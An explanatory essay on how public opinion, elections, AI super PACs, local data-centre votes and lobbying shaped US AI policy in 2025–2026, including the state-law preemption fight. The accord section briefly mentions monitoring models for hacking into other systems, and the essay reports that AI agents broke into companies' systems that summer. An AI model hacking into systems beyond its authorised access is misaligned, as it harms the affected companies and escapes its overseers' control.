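An experiment can test for causation. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six versions at random. The versions contained a story, expert information or, as a control, basic background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

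Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone clicked a link to learn more, or registered for or attended a webinar. Engagement was 28% higher than in the control group for emails with expert information and 34% higher for emails with stories. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with the control email, about 13 would have engaged with either of the others. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), the researchers' own account for a general audience, reports that legislators were as interested in ethics as in the economy, regardless of party. That makes it less likely that Congress neglected the public's ethical concerns simply because legislators were uninterested in ethics.

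The result is encouraging for someone like Ruth, who has a story about her daughter and no technical expertise. However, the emails came from a think tank, and an office might treat a letter from a constituent differently. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, so a person's chance of being heard may depend on how well her state funds its legislature. Legislators also risk almost nothing by clicking a link, whereas voting for a bill can make them enemies.

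### The fight over state AI laws

The dispute over preemption, in which the White House and its allies have tried to override state AI laws, has forced politicians to make decisions with downsides for them. The preemption proposals in Congress narrowed over about sixteen months.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Clause in the budget bill | AI laws in general, for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
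| Late 2025 | Clause for the defence bill | AI laws in general | Congress did not enact it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | AI laws that the administration considers "onerous" | No court ruling by late November 2026 |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Laws on AI development, and some on its use | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Laws on how companies build models, for three years | No vote on the House floor |
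| November 2026 | Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Pending |

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, made the first attempt to discourage states from regulating AI. His clause would have cut off states that regulated AI from $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, proposed the amendment that removed the clause.

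Opposition from state officials explains the clause's defeat better than public opinion does. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed the clause, as did attorneys general and state legislators from both parties. They had their own powers and budgets to defend, and Republican senators could hardly dismiss them as political opponents. Public opinion is a possible explanation, but few voters can have been following one clause of an enormous budget bill. Industry influence can't explain the defeat, because AI companies stood to gain from the clause. Blackburn may also have been thinking of the music industry. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a later draft of hers that would make AI companies liable for using a creator's voice or likeness without permission, which matters a lot to musicians in Nashville.

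The 99–1 vote also overstates opposition to preemption, because senators who liked the clause had little reason to vote for it once it was certain to lose. By September, Cruz was calling the idea "not at all dead", according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes preemption.

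Public opinion is a more plausible influence on the second attempt, because pollsters had asked about it directly. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which 57% opposed using the defence bill to block state AI laws and 19% supported it, although some opponents may have objected mainly to putting AI in a defence bill. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress in which 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who voted for preemption. People may say this about any vote they dislike and then forget it by election day. The article also reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, avoided taking a position that week, so the prospect of losing votes had not clearly swayed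 him.

Trump then acted without Congress. The order he signed on 11 December created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. Trump can't run for president again, and an executive order doesn't require votes from legislators who face reelection. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of the president's supporters opposed it. The industry's wishes and the president's views explain the order much better than public opinion does.

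An executive order can't repeal a state law, however. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes how several of the order's main steps had stalled by May while states were still legislating. But Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law that month, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over it and before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Pressure from a company and the federal government is a more likely cause of the change than public demand for weaker rules, although the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused it.

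The White House made concessions when it went back to Congress. Its March framework would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers, and would let local authorities decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). It would still stop states from regulating AI development. Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that the framework seemed designed to appeal to members of both parties who were wary of AI. The White House seems to have responded to public worries about children and electricity bills while trying to keep the part of preemption that mattered most to AI developers.

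House Republican leaders also hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports. Child safety is far more popular than preemption, so legislators who might have opposed preemption alone would have found it harder to vote against the package. Analysts in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) said large technology firms were lobbying Congress increasingly hard for a single national standard.

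In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. State officials from both parties still objected. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules would be especially costly for small firms.

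Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues put the seat count at 259–173 or better in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let stronger state laws stand, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. By replacing other members, voters gave Trahan a House majority that could pass the bill without Republican votes. This result is better evidence of public influence than the 99–1 vote, although people chose their candidates for many reasons besides state AI laws. As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides those laws, and the executive order is still in force.

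### Promises and laws in the autumn of 2026

A politician can respond to the public by making a speech, announcing a voluntary agreement with companies, introducing a bill or changing the law. A speech or voluntary agreement may change what companies do, but a company can later legally go back on its promise.

In mid-September, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Fifteen days later, he hosted AI executives at the White House and signed the voluntary accord with six of them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI.

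The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists what companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
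- an outside auditor that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

This resembles the outside testing that Ruth wants, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The public has little reason to trust an audit if the company hires the auditor and decides what the auditor examines. According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". Competitors may well report each other's failures, but they share an interest in avoiding stricter rules.

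Trump's change of tone was much larger than his change of policy. On the day of the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). According to the accord, however, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Trump also said the executives had agreed to give more money to schools near data centres or to take steps to reduce energy costs. That responds more directly to a public complaint, since local opposition can stop a company from building.

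It is hard to tell how far public opinion caused the accord. The midterm elections were five weeks away, so President Trump had reason to reassure voters on his party's behalf. But other events may also have contributed. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all called for slower development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also asked for government guardrails, so pressure from these companies can't fully explain why the accord was voluntary. Trump's belief that regulation would hold back the industry probably explains it better, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had encouraged him by playing down the danger.

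The administration has since become firmer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that its "SI Force", named after the president's preferred term "super intelligence", has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline makes it easier to check which developers have kept the promise.

Congress has responded with bills, which in September ranged from a requirement that developers be able to shut down their systems to a permanent ban on superintelligence. By early December, there were three bills that would create a much broader system of regulation. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

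| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Representative Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government standards |

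The MONITOR Act is closest to what Ruth wants, because outsiders would test advanced models and a company could not release one without approval. The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways, since it would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, during which companies might release several generations of models.

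Hashim and colleagues see the bills as real progress from vague calls for action on AI. But the bills are still only proposals, and members of Congress can get credit with voters for sponsoring bills that never pass. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even in the next Congress, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, and they will lack the two-thirds majority in both chambers needed to override a presidential veto.

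Any new law will therefore probably need Republican votes, and so far the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. More Republicans could support the bills if they fear losing office. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, has argued that his party should respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028. If one of these bills comes to a floor vote, researchers can check whether Republicans in close seats vote for it more often than those in safe ones.

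## Elections, campaign money and local votes

Members of Congress will fear losing office over AI only if enough voters choose between candidates based on that issue. But each voter has to express her views on AI, prices, immigration, war and everything else through a single choice. Her view on AI can affect the result only if it outweighs her other reasons for voting and the candidates disagree about AI.

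### One vote for many issues

Suppose Ruth and four neighbours are choosing between two parties. Party A wants strict AI rules and Party B does not. The parties also disagree about prices and immigration. Each voter chooses the party they agree with on at least two of the three issues.

| Voter | Agrees on AI | Agrees on prices | Agrees on immigration | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B | B | B |
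| Neighbour 1 | B | A | B | B |
| Neighbour 2 | B | B | A | B |
| Neighbour 3 | A | A | A | A |
| Neighbour 4 | A | A | A | A |

Party B can win an election 3–2 even if voters prefer Party A's position 3–2 on AI and on every other issue. Political theorists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. If Party A supports strict AI rules, Party B could then say that voters had rejected them, although 60% of voters want them.

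Real voters bundle issues in the same way. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans in the November 2026 midterms. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) puts the share of Republican voters who chose a Democrat at about 6%, compared with 5% in 2024. If slightly more than half of Republicans opposed a local data centre, as two polls before the election found, at most about one in nine of those opponents switched parties for any reason. Others may have shown their displeasure by not voting.

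Politicians also have to believe that the issue matters to voters. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would be most important to voters in November. Only 6% named AI or data centres, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. A member of Congress advised by these staff had little reason to spend time on an AI bill.

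WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac University poll said they were more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI. That preference can't help voters choose between two candidates who both promise guardrails, however much they care about the issue. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found candidates in both parties running advertisements against data centres.

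Such agreement can be a result of public pressure. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but during the campaign he announced a halt to new data centre permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the state kept issuing some permits until it shut down its automatic system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only" and won. Texans who opposed data centres had therefore moved policy somewhat before anyone voted.

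### Two networks of super PACs

Two funding networks tried to influence which candidates won and what those candidates thought about AI. Both work through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Super PACs mostly buy advertising for or against candidates. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so that it can have allies in whichever party wins.

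The spending and results in this table come from NDTV Profit. The donor details also come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation that overrides state AI laws | Stricter regulation |
| Donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million); other advocates of AI safety |
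| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections.

Leading the Future started first, in August 2025. Sledge describes both networks as following the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded for the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent some of it against politicians who wanted to regulate crypto, and supported friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties. This approach can influence even politicians the super PAC never attacks, because they may avoid the subject so that they don't become targets.

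Neither network was among the very largest spenders of 2026. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, mostly to support Republicans.

### What a win rate hides

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, even with two of the 48 still uncalled at the time of the count. Public First's won 59%. It would be easy to conclude that Leading the Future spent its money better, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. If *pᵢ* is candidate *i*'s chance of winning without the network's help, then

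*expected wins without the network = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ*

Suppose, for illustration, that without any advertising, 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 40% chance. On average, 38 of the first group and about three of the second would win, for a total of about 41.

Leading the Future's actual candidates may have had better or worse chances than these, but its spending followed a similar pattern. Sledge examined federal records in late October and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes backing near-certain winners as a way to gain or reward loyalty and to improve a win rate. Public First's lower win rate might reflect harder races, poorer judgement or bad luck, and the rate alone can't show which.

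White's *Election results* compares what crypto and AI super PACs wanted from the primaries for 88 seats with what happened. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 seats (91%), but only 72% of their money was spent on the winning side, because they spent more per seat, on average, where they lost.

White also looked at competitive general-election races, those that forecasters rated as toss-ups or leaning to one party. The side that the crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the first twelve races that news organisations called. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

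These figures reflect crypto spending much more than AI spending. Crypto groups spent over $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, about 86% of all the money on the losing side. Three of the nine losses involved no AI money. In the other six, AI groups spent roughly $7 million, some of it during primaries.

Combining the money also hides disagreements within the AI industry. White lists only two clear wins for the industries (the twelfth race had a mixed result). One was in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel, the architect of the state's AI law, defeated a Republican incumbent with help from Public First. Leading the Future probably did not welcome that result.

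Leading the Future's clearest general-election failure was in South Carolina, where it spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" and became the first Democrat to win a Senate seat there in more than two decades. But a super PAC that wastes money on a bad candidate in one state can still gain useful access to dozens of politicians elsewhere.

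It is unclear how much Leading the Future gained from its spending, because the winners don't have to do what their supporters want. The network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI.

However, the network doesn't need a majority. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A few friendly senators could therefore stop a bill or demand changes to it.

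### The primary that other legislators watched

The networks spent the most on a race for a seat in the House of Representatives. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI law, was running in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The district is heavily Democratic, so the winner of the primary was almost sure to go to Congress.

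Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower combined total, $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and still lost, so the larger sum didn't decide the race. The attacks may have hurt Bores, or Lasher may have been the stronger candidate. The result is also weak evidence of what the district's Democrats think of AI regulation, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, and a voter who wanted strict rules could have chosen either candidate.

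The campaign against Bores could still discourage other legislators from sponsoring AI bills. Before 2026, the sponsor of a state AI bill could expect complaints from lobbyists. Now she has to consider that an outside group might spend $8 million on advertisements against her if she ever runs for Congress, and she can't count on another group to spend $15 million defending her. Leading the Future's entire midterm spending would have paid for fewer than seven campaigns like the one against Bores, but nobody knows in advance who would be targeted, so the threat could affect many more politicians. Its effects would be hard to detect because there is no record of the bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

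Legislators could also draw the opposite lesson from what happened next. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again. Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Two other architects of major state AI laws, Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, won seats in Congress.

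Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters' anger over AI much more than the industry's money. Jacquez has an interest in persuading them of that, but the records of the three candidates who wrote AI laws give his prediction some support. Writing one made Bores a target, yet it doesn't seem to have stopped most of the three from advancing.

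### AI money on both sides

Some people will object that the contest between these networks had little to do with the public, because both take money from the AI industry. One represents investors and executives who want light rules, and Anthropic backs the other, Public First. If Public First wins, that may only mean one part of the industry has beaten another.

The objection is right that no voter authorised Amodei, Andreessen or Brockman to speak for her, and that Public First's support for stricter rules doesn't make it a representative of the people who want them. But the candidates it backs can still represent those people substantively. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so a congresswoman who votes for it is acting on their preference, whoever paid for her advertisements. Leading the Future asks politicians to do what most voters oppose, so it has to rely more on money, fear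 or voters' attention to other issues.

More worryingly, funders may narrow the choice voters have. Many people want to slow AI development, protect jobs or keep data centres out of their towns. NDTV Profit describes both networks as keen promoters of AI, and a company building frontier models has obvious reasons to prefer safety audits to a limit on the number of data centres it can use. It could also support rules that it can easily afford to follow but smaller competitors can't. If politicians can get money for opposing regulation or for supporting the kind that Anthropic likes, voters who want something else may have nobody to vote for.

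Anthropic's condition that its gift not be spent on elections doesn't remove this concern, because the nonprofit can spend the gift on its other work, which may leave Public First's other donors freer to pay for campaigns. Pro-regulation money from people outside the industry would be a better safeguard, but there was little of it. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, and she lost. The group's $612,000 was about 1% of what Public First spent.

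### Was the result a mandate on AI?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and many had campaigned against data centres. Several exit polls suggest that this position helped them. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports a similar result for "AI and data centers" together, so it is unclear whether voters were asked about data centres alone or about AI as well. In the same NBC poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and two-thirds said that AI will harm society more than it will help.

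None of these questions was about a rule for frontier models, and all of them named the issue for the voter. CNN instead asked voters for their top concern, and Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports that 39% said the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. Those figures total 100%, so AI was probably not an option, and the poll can't show how many people would have chosen it. CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue.

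The strongest evidence that AI moved votes comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026), written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 48% of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Much of that gap must exist because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres. But opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics.

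This is suggestive but doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote. A person who has already decided to vote Democratic because of petrol prices may come to oppose data centres after hearing Democratic candidates attack them. The survey also took place more than two months before the election.

The result has many other explanations. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. In CNN's exit poll, only 38% approved of Trump's performance. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, roughly four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on the president, and its polling found that most voters thought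 his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was wrong.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either the Public First or the Leading the Future network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Abbott lost even after turning against data centres. If voters had mainly been punishing politicians for being too friendly to the AI industry, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. A general swing against Republicans explains the results more easily, though few voters can have known which network supported whom, and Texans may not have believed Abbott's change of mind.

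AI probably made a difference in some places. In Ohio, Brown's advertisements called the Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and Brown won by 50% to 45.1%. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were hurting Husted. But Brown was already a well-known former senator, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against attributing the result directly to the issue.

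The explanations also overlap. Someone who votes against a Republican because a data centre has raised her electricity bill is voting on both AI and the cost of living. Researchers could try to separate the two by comparing the swing in districts where companies plan to build data centres with the swing in similar districts without such plans. On current evidence, opposition to data centres probably helped some Democrats, but voters were not telling Congress how to regulate frontier AI.

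### Where residents can say no

Local votes on data centres avoid the bundling problem because each one concerns only data centres. They are also the only decisions about AI on which ordinary residents have anything like a direct veto. A local council can refuse a data centre under its zoning rules, which govern what people may build where, or declare a moratorium, a temporary halt while officials write new rules. In some places, residents can put the question on the ballot by gathering signatures.

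On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that residents there rejected only an additional review for certain industrial projects. Other counts range from just under 40 to 44, partly because people disagree about which measures to include. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, includes advisory questions, which may not be binding.

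Capital B reports that citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures and that 77% of voters sided against data centre development. It also cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The spending had very little effect here, perhaps because people already had opinions about a large building near their homes. Spending may be more effective on other subjects. In California, billionaires outspent supporters of a proposed wealth tax by 250 to 1, and the tax appeared likely to fail, although it might have failed anyway.

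Many of the measures were narrower than a full ban. The most common limited how much electricity a data centre could draw, typically to 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary facilities but excludes the enormous ones AI companies want. Some communities paused approvals for 180 days. Others required a public vote on future projects. Port Washington, Wisconsin, had already adopted such a requirement for large tax-funded development districts in the spring, by 66% to 34%. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

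State law limits residents' power to veto data centres. A developer that already has its approvals may have vested rights, which a later vote can't take away. National Law Review suggests that restrictions could make existing data centres more valuable by reducing competition. If residents defeat a project, the company can also build in the next county, which protects their town but may move the noise and water use to people with less political power.

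A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show the conditions under which people might agree. In July, ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a survey for an advocacy group, asked voters to imagine a data centre that disclosed its electricity use, paid for all the electrical infrastructure it needed and went through a public review. Given those conditions, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would stop it. Napolitan News Service (2026) found in May that 49% favoured a data centre in their community and 40% opposed one, after being told what data centres do. Both questions were worded more favourably to data centres than most, and opposition grew later in the year. Still, some of the people who voted for a ban in November might have preferred to allow data centres on good terms.

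These votes are even weaker evidence of what people want done about frontier AI. When respondents to the August survey reported in The Conversation explained their views of data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Any of these concerns could lead someone to vote against a data centre. A resident who objects to the noise would object just as much whether the building was used to train a frontier model, store hospital records or stream films.

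If Tucson held such a vote, Ruth could help stop a data centre, but she could not use her ballot to require outside testing of the chatbot her daughter talks to. The company would keep running the chatbot on computers elsewhere. Enough local refusals could slow frontier AI development by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, which would please people who think it is moving too fast. But the refusals would slow careful and careless developers alike, and each town would decide for its own reasons.

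## Lobbying, privileged access and regulatory capture

Voters on those local measures answered one question about data centres on one day, whereas companies and other organised groups can approach the people who write AI policy all year, about any clause. Lobbying, which means trying to persuade officials directly, is legal, and Ruth does it when she writes to her senator. But organisations with paid staff do most of it, and they can do several things that she can't.

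### How organised groups influence policy

Lobbyists can supply information that officials lack, such as the results of a company's own safety tests. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a former congressional staffer who recalled witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange giving Congress helpful facts mixed with points that suited the company. A legislator without technical staff will struggle to separate the two.

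Technology companies can also influence the wording of a law, sometimes indirectly. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the text of Alex Bores's RAISE Act with text almost identical to SB 53, a Californian law, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports. The American Prospect describes how OpenAI and other technology companies had already helped to weaken SB 53. The original RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and Hochul's version dropped the ban. According to City & State New York (2025), the final deal added only a few stronger terms to the Californian text. Companies that had helped to weaken California's bill therefore got much of the same benefit in New York. Hochul's stated reason was that two leading technology states would share a single standard.

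A seat on an advisory body can matter even more, because the members may settle the contents of a law before most legislators see it. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, set up a working group on the state's AI law at the suggestion of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The bill that replaced the law was virtually identical to the group's draft, with one exception, according to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law*. The group's meetings were not fully public, and the bill passed in less than two weeks.

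People also move between government and companies, taking their contacts with them. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. When Schumer held his first forum on AI, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticised the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a clause that would have exempted the company from parts of the EU's AI Act.

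The least visible kind of influence is over which questions get debated. Rojas (2026) reports in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* that OpenAI published a 13-page paper in April 2026 calling for new taxes and a stronger safety net to help society withstand superintelligence. A legislator who starts from that paper will discuss how to protect people from the effects of superintelligence, and may never ask whether OpenAI should build it.

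### Why companies organise more easily than the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies with a lot at stake usually organise better than millions of people with a little at stake. Everyone who benefits from a law gets the benefit whether or not they helped to pass it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Leaving moral motives aside, someone will contribute only if

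*p × b > c*

where *p* is how much the contribution changes the chance of getting the policy, *b* is what the policy is worth to that contributor alone, and *c* is the cost of contributing.

Suppose a testing rule would be worth $20 a year to each of 260 million American adults and would cost each of five companies $200 million a year. The public would gain $5.2 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion. If one company spends $5 million on lobbying and cuts the rule's chance of adoption by five percentage points, it saves an average of $10 million a year, so lobbying is profitable even if the other four companies do nothing. If one adult gives $50 to a campaign for the rule and raises its chance of adoption by one in a million, her expected gain is 0.002 cents a year.

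The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "client politics" for policies that benefit one small interest at almost everybody else's expense, as Kiesling explains in *What is Regulatory Capture?* Rules for frontier AI have the opposite pattern, since a few companies would bear most of the cost and the benefits would be widely spread. Wilson thought such laws usually need an energetic politician or campaigner to champion them, and Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California fit this description.

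Large groups sometimes organise, which Olson explained by the benefits they offer only to members. AARP, which represents older Americans, attracts members partly with discounts, and can then lobby on their behalf. It spent $3.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, on subjects that included age discrimination by hiring software, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). People also organise out of conviction, or because a harm falls heavily on them. A data centre's noise greatly affects a few hundred households. This helps explain why residents have organised against data centres more effectively than the wider public has organised for tests of frontier models.

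### Who lobbies, and what they spend

According to Infobae, Nvidia declared spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a quarterly record for the company. These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. That can't fully explain it, because the choice of method doesn't change the sum of three declared figures.

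The methods do affect comparisons between the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic used the definition in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which covers contacts with Congress and a wide range of federal officials. Nvidia used the tax code's definition, which also includes lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public but covers fewer officials in the executive branch. Nvidia's $40,000 lead over Anthropic may therefore not reflect a real difference in lobbying.

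Older technology companies spend more. In the second quarter, Meta spent nearly $6 million and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $5.3 million, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. These sums are small compared with election spending. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores alone cost more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together declared for the third quarter. But many other organisations pay for lobbying on AI. Washington lobbyists earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026).

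Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) wrote *Generative Influence* for Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation. They searched federal lobbying filings for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles and found 1,024 organisations in 2025, up from 304 in 2022. These organisations employed 3,570 lobbyists, about a quarter of all those registered in Washington. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the accounting software company Intuit (51) and Amazon (48).

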